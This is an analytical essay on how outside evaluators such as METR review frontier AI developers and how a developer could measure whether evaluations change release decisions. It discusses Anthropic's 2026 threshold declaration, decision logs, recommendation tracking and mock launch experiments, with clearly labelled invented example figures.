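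Anthropic reported that none of the 16 employees it surveyed believed the model met the threshold. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) gives a fuller account, based on the survey questions and correspondence with the company. Five employees had at first chosen an answer other than the lowest-risk one. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, but not the 11 whose answers implied less risk. Four then gave the lowest-risk answer. The fifth never answered the question directly, and Anthropic counted that person as a no.

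The answers also contained less information than the summary implied. The lowest option on the form was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 40 percent would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 1 percent, so even a unanimous result could not have shown that the risk was very low. The survey's introduction described it as one of the main inputs for ruling the threshold in or out, and a heading referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording might have encouraged low answers.

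An outsider with only the published report could not have found the miscounted answer or the wording of the form. But METR received only summaries of the follow-up conversations with the five employees, so it could not check whether Anthropic had pressed them hard, though it had no reason to think so. METR found the report's summaries generally consistent with what Anthropic had told it in correspondence, but both accounts came from Anthropic.

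METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but found the evidence in the report inadequate to show this. It relied instead on its own tests of the model and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 had automated a dangerous field of research. METR had this second kind of evidence only because Anthropic had already released the model.

The review came too late to affect the release. METR began it on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, and published on 8 May. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it redacted nothing.

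The review affected the risk report. METR wrote one version of its review about the report as it stood on 27 April and another about the report as it expected Anthropic to correct it. The second version omits the complaint about the miscounted answer. This is one of the clearest records of an outside reviewer influencing a developer, because the versions are dated and the reason for the difference is stated. However, the correction only changed how the report described a survey, and Anthropic's conclusion about the model stayed the same.

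### METR's assessment of November 2026

METR also recommended that Anthropic track better indicators of its progress, such as how efficiently its algorithms use computing power. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR staff examined data of this kind at the company, separately from the embedded team's work and under different terms. METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on algorithms and computing power, and internal surveys. It also conducted about 15 interviews, whose agreed scope excluded particularly sensitive topics.

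On 5 November, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to passages quoted by thezvi, METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though with a great deal of uncertainty.

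METR could check employees' self-reports against internal data. Staff who used the most capable internal model estimated in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little thought and partly because one person's output is not the same as the company's progress. Surveys of EIA practitioners have a similar weakness, but the researchers seldom had a second measure to compare with the answers.

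METR also published a review of the August risk report that day. In August, Anthropic had said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but it did not believe AI had yet doubled the pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR compared the public report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

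The two doublings measure different things. Anthropic compared its speed with what it would have been without AI, while METR compared Anthropic's speed with that of an earlier period and counted increases from every cause. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80 percent of the increase, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.8 times the earlier rate. But researchers were already getting some help from AI in the earlier period, so the total effect of AI would be larger than that. METR's figures therefore imply a speedup close to a doubling by Anthropic's measure, but they don't establish whether it was above or below two times.

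### Whether METR's work led Anthropic to declare its threshold met

Five days later, Anthropic declared that it had met its Responsible Scaling Policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Either an observed or an expected speed-up can meet the threshold, and Anthropic cited what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not what it had observed from current models. The timing suggests that METR may have influenced the declaration, but doesn't establish that it did.

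| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's risk report puts the effect of AI on its research at less than a doubling |
| 12 August | METR begins its assessment |
| September | Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimates a speed-up of at least 1.5 times |
| 29 October | METR finishes its assessment |
| 2 November | Anthropic says future models may soon reach the threshold and current ones have not |
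| 5 November | METR publishes |
| 10 November | Anthropic declares the threshold met |

Anthropic certainly knew METR's conclusions before 10 November, because METR had sent it a report of about 100 pages to redact. The conclusions could therefore have influenced the declaration. In process tracing this is only a hoop test, which can rule out influence but not confirm it, because Anthropic would have known the conclusions either way.

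Several facts suggest that Anthropic was already moving towards the declaration. Its own published estimates had been rising, from at least 1.5 times in the Opus 5.5 system card to 1.7 times in the card for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's comparable figure was 1.9, and it was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Anthropic also made its statement about future models to TechCrunch three days before METR published, according to Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A*. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.)

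On 5 November, Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder and officer responsible for the policy, wrote that the company would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood under that policy. He added that Anthropic had started the process with METR earlier in the year "in anticipation of progress continuing to accelerate". If so, the same expectation may explain both why Anthropic invited METR and why it later declared the threshold met.

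METR could still have influenced Anthropic in private. The two Anthropic researchers who knew most about measuring the acceleration met METR's staff frequently during the 11 weeks. METR's questions could have changed the researchers' estimates well before 2 November. If so, Anthropic's own analysis would already have included some of METR's.

The best evidence for influence is the change in Anthropic's position between 2 and 10 November. Anthropic first said that future models might soon reach the threshold, then said that its expectations about future models were enough to meet it. METR's is the only published measurement from those eight days that explains the change. Between the two statements, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, based on the report and the policy, the threshold seemed to have been crossed already. Anthropic would have faced awkward questions if it had kept saying "soon" after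 that. But it did not adopt Cotra's view, since it cited its expectations about future models rather than current models.

Most likely, METR affected the timing or firmness of Anthropic's declaration, and Anthropic would have made a similar one within a few months anyway. The evidence for even that much influence is weak to moderate. It would be much stronger if a draft from late October contained a statement that the threshold had not been met, and someone had changed that statement after reading METR's report. If a draft from early August already contained the declaration, METR could not have caused it.

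The declaration was also not a deployment decision. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 the day before. When Anthropic delayed a model at the end of the month, Amodei attributed the delay to weak safeguards, not to this threshold. Even if METR caused the declaration, outsiders know of no release that changed as a result.

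### Small teams, redactions and dependence

Anthropic compares the embedded team to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. A bank knows more about its own risks than any outsider does, so the examiners work on site to spot dangerous risk-taking in time. Anthropic concedes that the comparison is imperfect.

Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic. He told Global Security Mag that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of established procedure, whereas "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". In his view, they would spend most of their time keeping up with documents and would leave some things unreviewed. This is a strong objection to any claim that METR has certified Anthropic as a whole. It matters less for a narrow question, because six people with the right records could reconstruct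 a single launch quite thoroughly. But if Anthropic influenced which launch they studied, the result might not be typical.

Bank examiners also have a legal right of access, so a bank can't ask them to leave. METR is at Anthropic by invitation. But METR can publish its findings, whereas examiners' reports on individual banks normally stay confidential. A finding that Anthropic ignores may therefore still reach legislators and customers.

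How much METR can publish depends on the agreement. For the November assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to make faster progress, which would increase the danger.

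That argument is reasonable for training methods, but it would not justify redacting the date an executive read a test result, since a competitor could learn little from it. Evidence about influence may therefore be easier to publish than evidence about acceleration, unless a company objects because the evidence is embarrassing. The embedded team's terms are better suited to publishing evidence about influence, because Anthropic can redact only listed categories. However, those terms have not yet been tested on a case as hard as the November report.

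The objection about dependence is harder to answer. Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. METR takes no payment from developers, but it acknowledges that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it model access and free usage, which it needs for its research. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, say METR is not truly independent of Anthropic because both have ties to the same AI safety movement. Anthropic pays another evaluator, Accenture, directly for the first phase of its work, though Anthropic thinks a government or a dedicated fund should eventually pay for such reviews.

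METR's record counts somewhat against the suspicion. It called the evidence in Anthropic's February report inadequate and said that another report understated the company's acceleration. But neither criticism did Anthropic much harm. METR agreed with the February report's conclusion, and some investors would welcome news that a company's products are improving twice as fast. A published finding that Anthropic had released a model against its own testers' advice would be better evidence of independence. METR is also shorter of access than of money, having raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

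### Former staff, board members and court records

Former employees can describe launch discussions that an access agreement may not cover. The employees who told the Washington Post about hurried tests of GPT-4o gave details that no system card contained. But each person saw only part of the process, and someone who left after losing an argument about safety may remember the warning as clearer than it was. Former employees who still own shares or have signed confidentiality agreements also have reasons to say less.

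Even board members may know little about a release. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said in a podcast interview in May 2024 that the board did not know in advance about the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 and learned of it from Twitter. Toner had voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive, so she is not a neutral source. If her account is accurate, the board could not have considered any evaluation before that launch, and a researcher could not learn from its minutes whether one affected the decision.

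Courts can obtain evidence that voluntary reviewers cannot, because each side in a lawsuit can demand the other's internal messages and witnesses testify under oath. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, for example, made public emails that the company's founders wrote years before anyone expected a trial. Process tracing depends on such records, and the evidence that state attorneys general ordered OpenAI to preserve in 2026 could supply more.

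Litigation is still a poor way to study ordinary launches. It usually follows visible harm, so it rarely covers models that a company held back or released without trouble. Lawyers quote the messages that help their side, judges may seal the rest, and a settlement can end the case before any of it becomes public. A legislature could act sooner. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thezvi thinks legislators should also want to see METR's unredacted report.

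### Securities filings

Anthropic made its threshold declaration in a securities filing. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Investors can sue over a materially false or misleading statement in it, generally without proving that the company meant to deceive them. The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* explains that SEC staff also read drafts and may ask the company to support its claims or say more about risks. Regulators don't normally check system cards this way.

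Liability makes false statements expensive, but it also encourages companies to warn of everything that might go wrong. According to The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, Anthropic warned in its filing of 26 October that it might discover a model's capabilities only after deployment and then have to withdraw or retrain the model at significant expense. The warning protects the company if that happens, but readers can't tell from it whether an evaluation has ever led Anthropic to withdraw a model.

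A company's account of its safety decisions may also depend on the intended audience. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi judges that the filing played down both the dangers and the company's willingness to pay for safety, unlike Amodei's October list of costly safety decisions. A researcher who finds the same delay described as a sacrifice in one document and as routine in the other should trust neither description without records from the time.

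Legal liability was a weaker check on the declaration of 10 November than it might seem. An investor could use test results to disprove a false statement about current models, but it is much harder to show that a company did not really expect something. The declaration was also not obviously against Anthropic's commercial interest. The same amended filing set a price of $70 to $78 a share, and a buyer could read a threshold for faster progress as a reason to pay more.

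The great advantage of filings is that their drafts survive. Anthropic submitted its first draft confidentially in June, and that draft, five amendments and the public version of 26 October are now all on the SEC's website. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compared them and found, for example, that a boast about how quickly businesses had adopted Anthropic's products was gone. It attributed the cut to SEC staff before their letters were public. The National Law Review is more cautious, noting that companies also revise filings for their own reasons. Researchers face the same difficulty when they compare draft and final environmental impact statements.

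A researcher could compare the wording about the threshold in each draft with the amendments of 2 and 10 November, and then read the SEC's letters once they are public. If SEC staff had asked Anthropic in October to clarify its position, the SEC might have influenced the declaration more than METR did.

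## How influence could be measured inside a developer

Outsiders who study a launch usually work from records that people kept for other purposes, such as drafts of a securities filing. A developer could collect better evidence by recording what its decision-makers intend before they see test results, or by running experiments on its own review process.

A developer would first have to decide what to count. Evaluators of public programmes have studied the use of their work for decades, but *Mapping Evaluation Use* (Searle, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) found 28 terms for it in 47 articles. Of the 29 articles that chose the word "use", 18 did not define it, and most of the empirical studies were case studies without explicit measures of impact. For a launch, the developer could count any change the evaluation causes in whether the model is released, when, to whom or with what safeguards.

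The table lists five designs, starting with the one that is worst at separating an evaluation's effect from other causes.

| Design | What it needs | What it can show | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interviews | Private access to everyone involved, soon after the decision | What people think they would have done otherwise | Choose or coach the people interviewed |
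| Recommendation tracking | A numbered list of evaluators' advice, with a reply to each item | Whether the developer acted on the advice | Ask only for advice that is easy to follow |
| Rules fixed before testing | A dated rule that links each possible result to an action | Whether the decision followed the result | Set the threshold out of reach, or move it |
| Decision log | Each decider's plan and confidence, before and after the results | How often plans changed once results arrived | Record a plan that nobody means to carry out |
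| Experiments | Reviewers whom someone assigns at random to different information | The average effect of results on reviewers' choices | Run them only on easy cases |

### Interviews

An interviewer can ask everyone who took part in a launch decision what they would have done without the test, much as Wood and Jones asked British planning officers about environmental impact assessment (EIA). A developer could get better answers if it held the interviews within days of the decision, before colleagues settle on a shared account, and included the people who lost the argument.

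The interviewer should also ask executives what they would have decided after a good result and, separately, what they would have decided without any test. An executive who held a model back after a bad result might have released it after a good one, but might also have held it back if nobody had tested it.

Even honest people can't report influence they didn't notice. Searle and colleagues quote a definition of influence that includes changes people make because of an evaluation without realizing it. An executive might hear about a worrying test result in passing, become more cautious about the launch, and later remember the doubt as their own.

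METR's interviews at Anthropic in 2026 were about the speed of the company's research and not how it decides on launches.

### Tracking recommendations

According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company recorded which outside recommendations it adopted for gpt-oss, its open-weight model, and gave reasons for declining the others.

OpenAI reported adopting 9 of METR's 17 recommendations, while METR (2025) lists 8 as implemented. The difference may come from a request for clear criteria for classifying a model as highly capable, which METR considers only partly addressed.

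The rules for the review matter more than the disputed item. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that would improve its testing and that it could carry out within 14 business days. It did not ask METR whether to release the model's weights. A reviewer who thought OpenAI should wait two months could not have recommended that under these rules, so the adoption rate doesn't show whether OpenAI would have followed such advice.

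International organisations have tracked recommendations for much longer. GEF IEO, the evaluation office of the Global Environment Facility, reviewed 186 recommendations from 2006 to 2021 and found that managers had fully or substantially adopted 74 percent. It also checked 435 of the managers' self-assessments against its own ratings. GAO's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) shows that, by March 2025, Congress and federal agencies had fully addressed 71 percent of the 2,049 matters and recommendations that GAO, the US federal audit office, had raised since 2011. But they had 14 years to act on some of these. Advice on an AI release can influence the launch only if the developer adopts it within weeks, so developers should report adoption before and after launch separately.

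Such a system can go wrong, as it did at the World Bank. The news site Devex reports that more than 90 percent of the actions in managers' plans were rated "substantial or above" for implementation, yet the Bank's Independent Evaluation Group (IEG) accused managers of failing to act on most of its advice. The plans were often "unambitious", which made them easy to complete, and staff called the tracking a "box-ticking exercise". According to IEG's *Management Action Record*, the Bank ended the action plans and their implementation ratings in a reform that a board committee endorsed in September 2020. IEG now rates progress towards the outcomes it wanted, according to its *Post Evaluation Actions*. An AI developer could likewise record whether jailbreaks became rarer, as well as whether engineers added a filter.

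Evaluators can also distort the count by recommending what managers already plan to do. ECG, a group of development banks' evaluation offices, warns that the rate at which managers agree with recommendations is "by no means an indicator of success". To detect recommendations that match existing plans, the developer could list its planned changes before it reads the evaluation. Any recommendation already on the list would count as agreement, not influence.

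Developers' responses to evaluators' recommendations also need more than two categories. A developer may fix a problem in a different way from the one the evaluators proposed. *Evaluating governance in a clinical and translational research organization* includes a category for this, "implemented using an alternative approach". Recommendations that were declined with a reason should also be recorded separately from those that nobody answered.

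### Rules written before testing

A safety framework with specific enough rules can also be used to measure an evaluation's influence. Suppose a developer writes in January that if novices complete more than 40 percent of a laboratory protocol with a model's help, only verified biologists will get its biology features, and that otherwise everyone will. Once the result is available in March, an outsider can check whether the company followed the rule. If it did, and had no other reason to restrict the features, the result determined who got them.

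OpenAI may already have such rules. METR twice asked how the company decides whether a model has reached its "High" capability threshold. OpenAI first described a holistic process and later said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it registered them, so METR could not use them to check the decision. METR would prefer developers to publish thresholds and keep them the same from one model to the next. As a compromise, it suggests that developers update their thresholds regularly but show them to the public or outside reviewers before any evaluation that uses them.

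A written rule may not change what people do. Canadian researchers ran a randomised trial of the Canadian CT Head Rule, which helps emergency doctors decide which patients with head injuries need a scan. *Using patient management as a surrogate for patient health outcomes* (Staub, Lord and colleagues, 2012) reports that introducing the rule did not reduce the number of scans. Checking a developer's decisions against its rules should therefore include every case in which executives made an exception.

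If there are many decisions to study, researchers could also compare those where the result was just above a threshold with those where it was just below. A filter that misses 5.1 percent of dangerous requests is about as good as one that misses 4.9 percent, so if engineers delay the first and ship the second, a 5 percent limit is probably the reason. A developer makes too few major releases for this comparison, but it might check hundreds of filters in different languages. The comparison would fail if engineers repeated the test until the score fell just under the limit, much as Indian companies kept their mines just under 5 hectares. The record therefore has to include every test run and the date of every change to the limit.

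### A decision log

A decision log records each decision-maker's plan before the evaluation results arrive and their decision afterwards. Unlike a dated release plan, it includes each person's views and how sure they are.

It is hard to tell whether any AI developer keeps such a log. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, write that far less is known about how companies decide on internal deployment than about public releases. They add that risk management standards require organisations to record and review the results of risk assessments, and that some rules for frontier AI require companies to give their reasons for going ahead. A log would also record the plan made before the results were known, which is what a researcher needs most.

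Doctors have used this method since at least the 1970s to find out whether a scan changes treatment. *Amyloid PET and clinical management in a diverse, cognitively impaired population* (Windon, Gatsonis and colleagues, 2025) reports on 5,757 patients in the United States with memory and thinking problems. Specialists wrote a treatment plan for each patient before a brain scan for amyloid, a protein linked to Alzheimer's disease. About 90 days after the scan, plans for medication or counselling had changed for 59 percent of patients. The researchers had predicted more than 30 percent.

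The study had no comparison group, so that figure does not measure the effect of the scan. Some plans would have changed without a scan, because patients' symptoms can change in three months and a new Alzheimer's drug became available during the study.

The plan written beforehand may also be unreliable. Staub and colleagues explain that doctors may take less care over it than over a real decision, because they know they can revise it. *Quality assessment of diagnostic before-after studies* (Meads and Davenport, 2009) adds that a doctor may put off a firm diagnosis when another test is coming. An AI executive could likewise write "release" without much thought and rely on the tests to catch any problem. The log would then show more influence than the tests had.

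Windon and colleagues reduced this problem by asking doctors to assume that no amyloid scan would ever be available. A developer could ask, "What would you do if no more results were coming?" It should not accept "wait for the tests" as an answer, because that doesn't say what people would do without them. People may also stick to a plan because they wrote it down, which would make the tests look less influential. Keeping the entries private would reduce the pressure to be consistent.

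Someone outside the launch team should keep the first entries. In *Phase IV noninferiority controlled randomized trial*, a study of a test for lactase deficiency, doctors could not see their first questionnaire when they completed the second, which made it harder to adjust one answer to suit the other.

Recording decision-makers' confidence before and after they see an evaluation can reveal influence even when the decision stays the same. Staub and colleagues describe a trial in which scans of patients with back pain made doctors more confident in their diagnoses but did not change treatment plans. At an AI company, a bad evaluation result might lower the security chief's confidence in a launch from 90 percent to 60 percent, and the chief might still vote for it. One more bad result might then stop the launch.

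Researchers can also grade an evaluation's impact on each decision. *The utility of 18 F-FDG PET/CT for suspected recurrent breast cancer* rated a scan's impact as high if doctors changed the type or aim of treatment, and medium if they changed how they delivered it. Impact was low if the scan gave no reason to change the plan, and "no impact" meant that treatment conflicted with the evidence after the scan. A launch log needs the same distinction between low and no impact, because otherwise a company that releases a safe model as planned would look the same as one that ignores a warning.

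### An invented log of 40 launch reviews

Suppose a developer logs 40 launch reviews, including updates and new tools as well as major models (all numbers here are invented). Before the evaluation results arrive, the developer plans to release in 34 cases and hold in 6.

| Plan before the results | Released without added safeguards | Released with added safeguards | Held | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
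| Release | 26 | 5 | 3 | 34 |
| Hold | 2 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 28 | 5 | 7 | 40 |

Three planned releases became holds and two planned holds became releases, for a total of five reversals, or 12.5 percent of decisions. Another five releases gained safeguards, which brings the total to 10 changed decisions, or 25 percent. The number of holds rose only from six to seven, so counting holds alone would miss most of these changes.

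The 25 percent is not yet an estimate of influence, because some plans would have changed anyway. A competitor might have launched first, or engineers might have found a fault that had nothing to do with the tests. Staub and colleagues recommend reporting changes separately for each kind of test result, which helps to estimate how many had other causes. Suppose the 34 planned releases divide like this:

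| Test result | Planned releases | Held or given safeguards | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worrying | 9 | 6 | 67% |
| Reassuring | 25 | 2 | 8% |

A reassuring result gives no reason for more caution, so the two changes in the second row probably had other causes. If those causes were as common among the nine models with worrying results, they would account for about 0.7 of the six changes there. The tests would then be responsible for about five of the eight moves towards caution, and about three would have happened anyway. This estimate assumes that the other causes are unrelated to the test results, which would be false if, for example, a public scandal made testers stricter and executives more cautious in the same month.

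These figures also miss anticipatory influence, because engineers may have made the model safer before the log starts. Starting the log at the beginning of training would catch some of these decisions. The developer could also keep some tests secret from its engineers. Weidinger and colleagues recommend this for tests meant to provide assurance of safety, so that engineers don't work towards the score. If a model passes the test its engineers expected but fails a secret test of the same danger, the engineers probably prepared for the expected test without removing the danger.

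### What a small number of releases can show

Most developers would have far fewer than 40 major launches to study. Suppose one logs ten releases and finds no reversals. If evaluation results reversed 26 percent of decisions, the chance of seeing none in ten would be 0.74 to the tenth power, or about 5 percent. At 95 percent confidence, the record therefore rules out only reversal rates above about 26 percent, so the true rate could still be the 12.5 percent in the invented log.

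To rule out a rate above 5 percent, the developer would need 59 releases in a row without a reversal. At five major models a year, that would take about 12 years, and the company, its tests and its executives would change in the meantime. Even the five reversals in 40 reviews are compatible with a true rate of about 4 to 27 percent.

Logging smaller decisions, such as giving a model a new tool or letting more staff use it, would provide more cases. But executives who delay a small update may still refuse to delay a flagship model, so the two kinds of decision need separate counts. Developers could also pool their logs if they used the same definitions.

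### Contribution analysis for single decisions

When there are too few cases for statistics, a developer can study its most important decisions one at a time. One method is contribution analysis, which the Canadian evaluator John Mayne developed around 2000. The analyst writes down the steps by which the evaluation was supposed to affect the decision, checks the evidence for each, and considers what else could have produced the same outcome. Critics then look for weak points in this account, and the analyst collects more evidence on them.

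For one of the five invented releases that gained safeguards, the expected sequence might be that testers found a jailbreak, reported it to the review panel, and persuaded the panel to recommend a filter, which executives then approved. If the panel's minutes show that it recommended the filter before the testers reported the jailbreak, their report could not have prompted the recommendation. If the evidence supports every step but a large customer had also asked for the filter, the analyst might conclude that the test contributed but was not the only cause.

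Contribution analysis uses much of the same evidence as process tracing, but starts from how the evaluation was supposed to work. It does not quantify the size of the effect. A convincing chain of steps is also easy to construct afterwards, so the developer should write down the expected steps when it plans the evaluation.

### Experiments with timing and mock launch files

An experiment can remove much of the doubt about what a developer would have decided without the evaluation results. In one design, all reviewers see the results before the decision, but at different times. Suppose testing finishes on Monday and the company will decide on Friday. A random half of the review panel gets the results on Monday and the other half on Wednesday, and everyone votes privately on Tuesday. The difference between the two halves' votes, averaged over many launches, is an estimate of how the results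 affect votes.

This experiment works only if reviewers don't discuss the launch before they vote. Eight reviewers and ten launches would produce 80 votes, but votes on the same launch depend on the same result, so they provide less evidence than 80 independent cases. Executives may also overrule the panel, in which case the experiment measures influence on the panel's advice but not on the release.

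A serious warning must go to everyone at once. The developer should set in advance a level of severity above which the experiment stops, and someone outside the launch team should be able to stop it at any time. The experiment can then include only results that raise modest concerns, so it can't show how reviewers respond to the most dangerous findings.

Medical researchers sometimes randomise who gets a test. Staub and colleagues consider this the best design, and one of their examples is a trial that gives only some surgical patients a rapid blood-clotting test. Such trials are defensible because doctors are unsure whether the test helps and patients can refuse to take part. But a developer could not justify hiding a real warning about an AI model, whatever it might learn about its own decision-making. The testers would already know of the danger, members of the public who had never agreed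 to take part would be at risk, and the company could not recall a model whose weights it had published.

A developer could randomise extra testing that it can't afford for every model. If it can pay outside experts to examine only half of its minor updates, it could choose that half by lottery and compare what happens to the two groups. Every update would still get the tests that the safety framework requires, and the developer would act at once on any danger the experts found.

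A developer can use mock launch files to study how alarming test results affect release decisions. Reviewers read about a fictional model and decide whether to release it. Every file describes the same model, customers and launch date, but a random half contain a mild test result and the rest an alarming one. Suppose 6 of 20 reviewers hold the model back after the mild result and 14 of 20 after the alarming one. The difference is 40 percentage points, although with so few reviewers the true difference could be anywhere from about 12 to 68 points.

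The files could also vary the pressure to launch, since a high enough cost of delay made the test result irrelevant in the worked example. Half of the files with each result could mention a competitor that will launch next week. If the alarming result stops most launches when no competitor is mentioned but few when one is, the developer's tests are likely to lose their influence when a competitor is about to launch.

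Delaying a fictional model is easier than delaying a real one because nobody loses a customer or a bonus. Reviewers who know that the company is studying them may also give the answer that sounds responsible. Putting an unlabeled fictional file in the real queue would avoid this, but it could take testers away from a real danger or teach staff to suspect that warnings are fake. A better method would be to label the files as fictional and compare each reviewer's answers with their entries in the decision log. A reviewer who stops every dangerous fictional model but no real one with similar results is probably responding to something that the mock files left out.

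### Why a target for reversals would fail

Once a developer can count reversals, its board or a regulator may want to set a target. Weidinger and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If managers had to reverse 15 percent of launches, they could meet the target by logging launch plans they never intended to carry out and then reversing them, and customers would get the same models as before.

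The target would also penalise good engineering, because a team that removes a danger during training would have no reversal to report and would score below a team that left the same fault until the last week. A company that wanted few reversals, perhaps to show investors that its launches were reliable, could fill in the log late or discourage testers from reporting doubts.

More influence isn't always better. Searle and colleagues observe that many studies assume more use of evaluations is beneficial and rarely discuss inappropriate use. In a medical example from Staub and colleagues, adding MRI scans before breast cancer surgery led some women to have more extensive operations, sometimes because of a false alarm, and a randomised trial found that the scans did not reduce the number of repeat operations. Counting the changes in a launch log also doesn't show whether they made anyone safer.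 Some of the added safeguards might block harmless questions and stop few attackers.

### Indicators that an outside reviewer could publish

A reviewer with access to the log could publish several figures together, which would make it harder to improve one by manipulating another. The examples below are invented and cover one year.

| Indicator | Example | What it helps to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews with a plan recorded before the results | 38 of 40 | Plans written or changed afterwards |
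| Changes towards caution after worrying and after reassuring results | 6 of 9 and 2 of 25 | Changes with other causes |
| Times a fixed rule applied, and what happened | 7 followed, 1 exception, 1 rule changed first | Thresholds that move when a model reaches them |
| Median time between results and decision, and decisions made before results | 6 days; 3 decisions | Tests that arrive too late to matter |
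| Urgent recommendations before launch | 9 adopted, 2 declined with reasons, 1 unanswered | Advice that the developer ignored |

None of these figures reveals how a model works, what questions a test contained or how someone could defeat a safeguard. The reviewer should check some of the recorded plans against engineering work and customer contracts, then add a short judgement on whether the plans were realistic. If a developer has only a few launches a year, readers might guess which model a figure refers to, so the reviewer could combine two years of figures or publish them after a delay.

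The developer and reviewer would need to agree on the indicators before the work starts. METR's review of gpt-oss originally mentioned differences between a draft of OpenAI's paper and the published version, in the passage on whether OpenAI had clarified its thresholds. METR removed the reference at the request of OpenAI, which considers the content of drafts confidential. OpenAI's published sample contract terms also require outside testers to get written approval before publishing. Under terms like these, a company could block publication of a count of changed plans by arguing that the original plans were confidential. An agreement that lists the figures in advance, and lets the reviewer publish them even if they are embarrassing, would prevent this.
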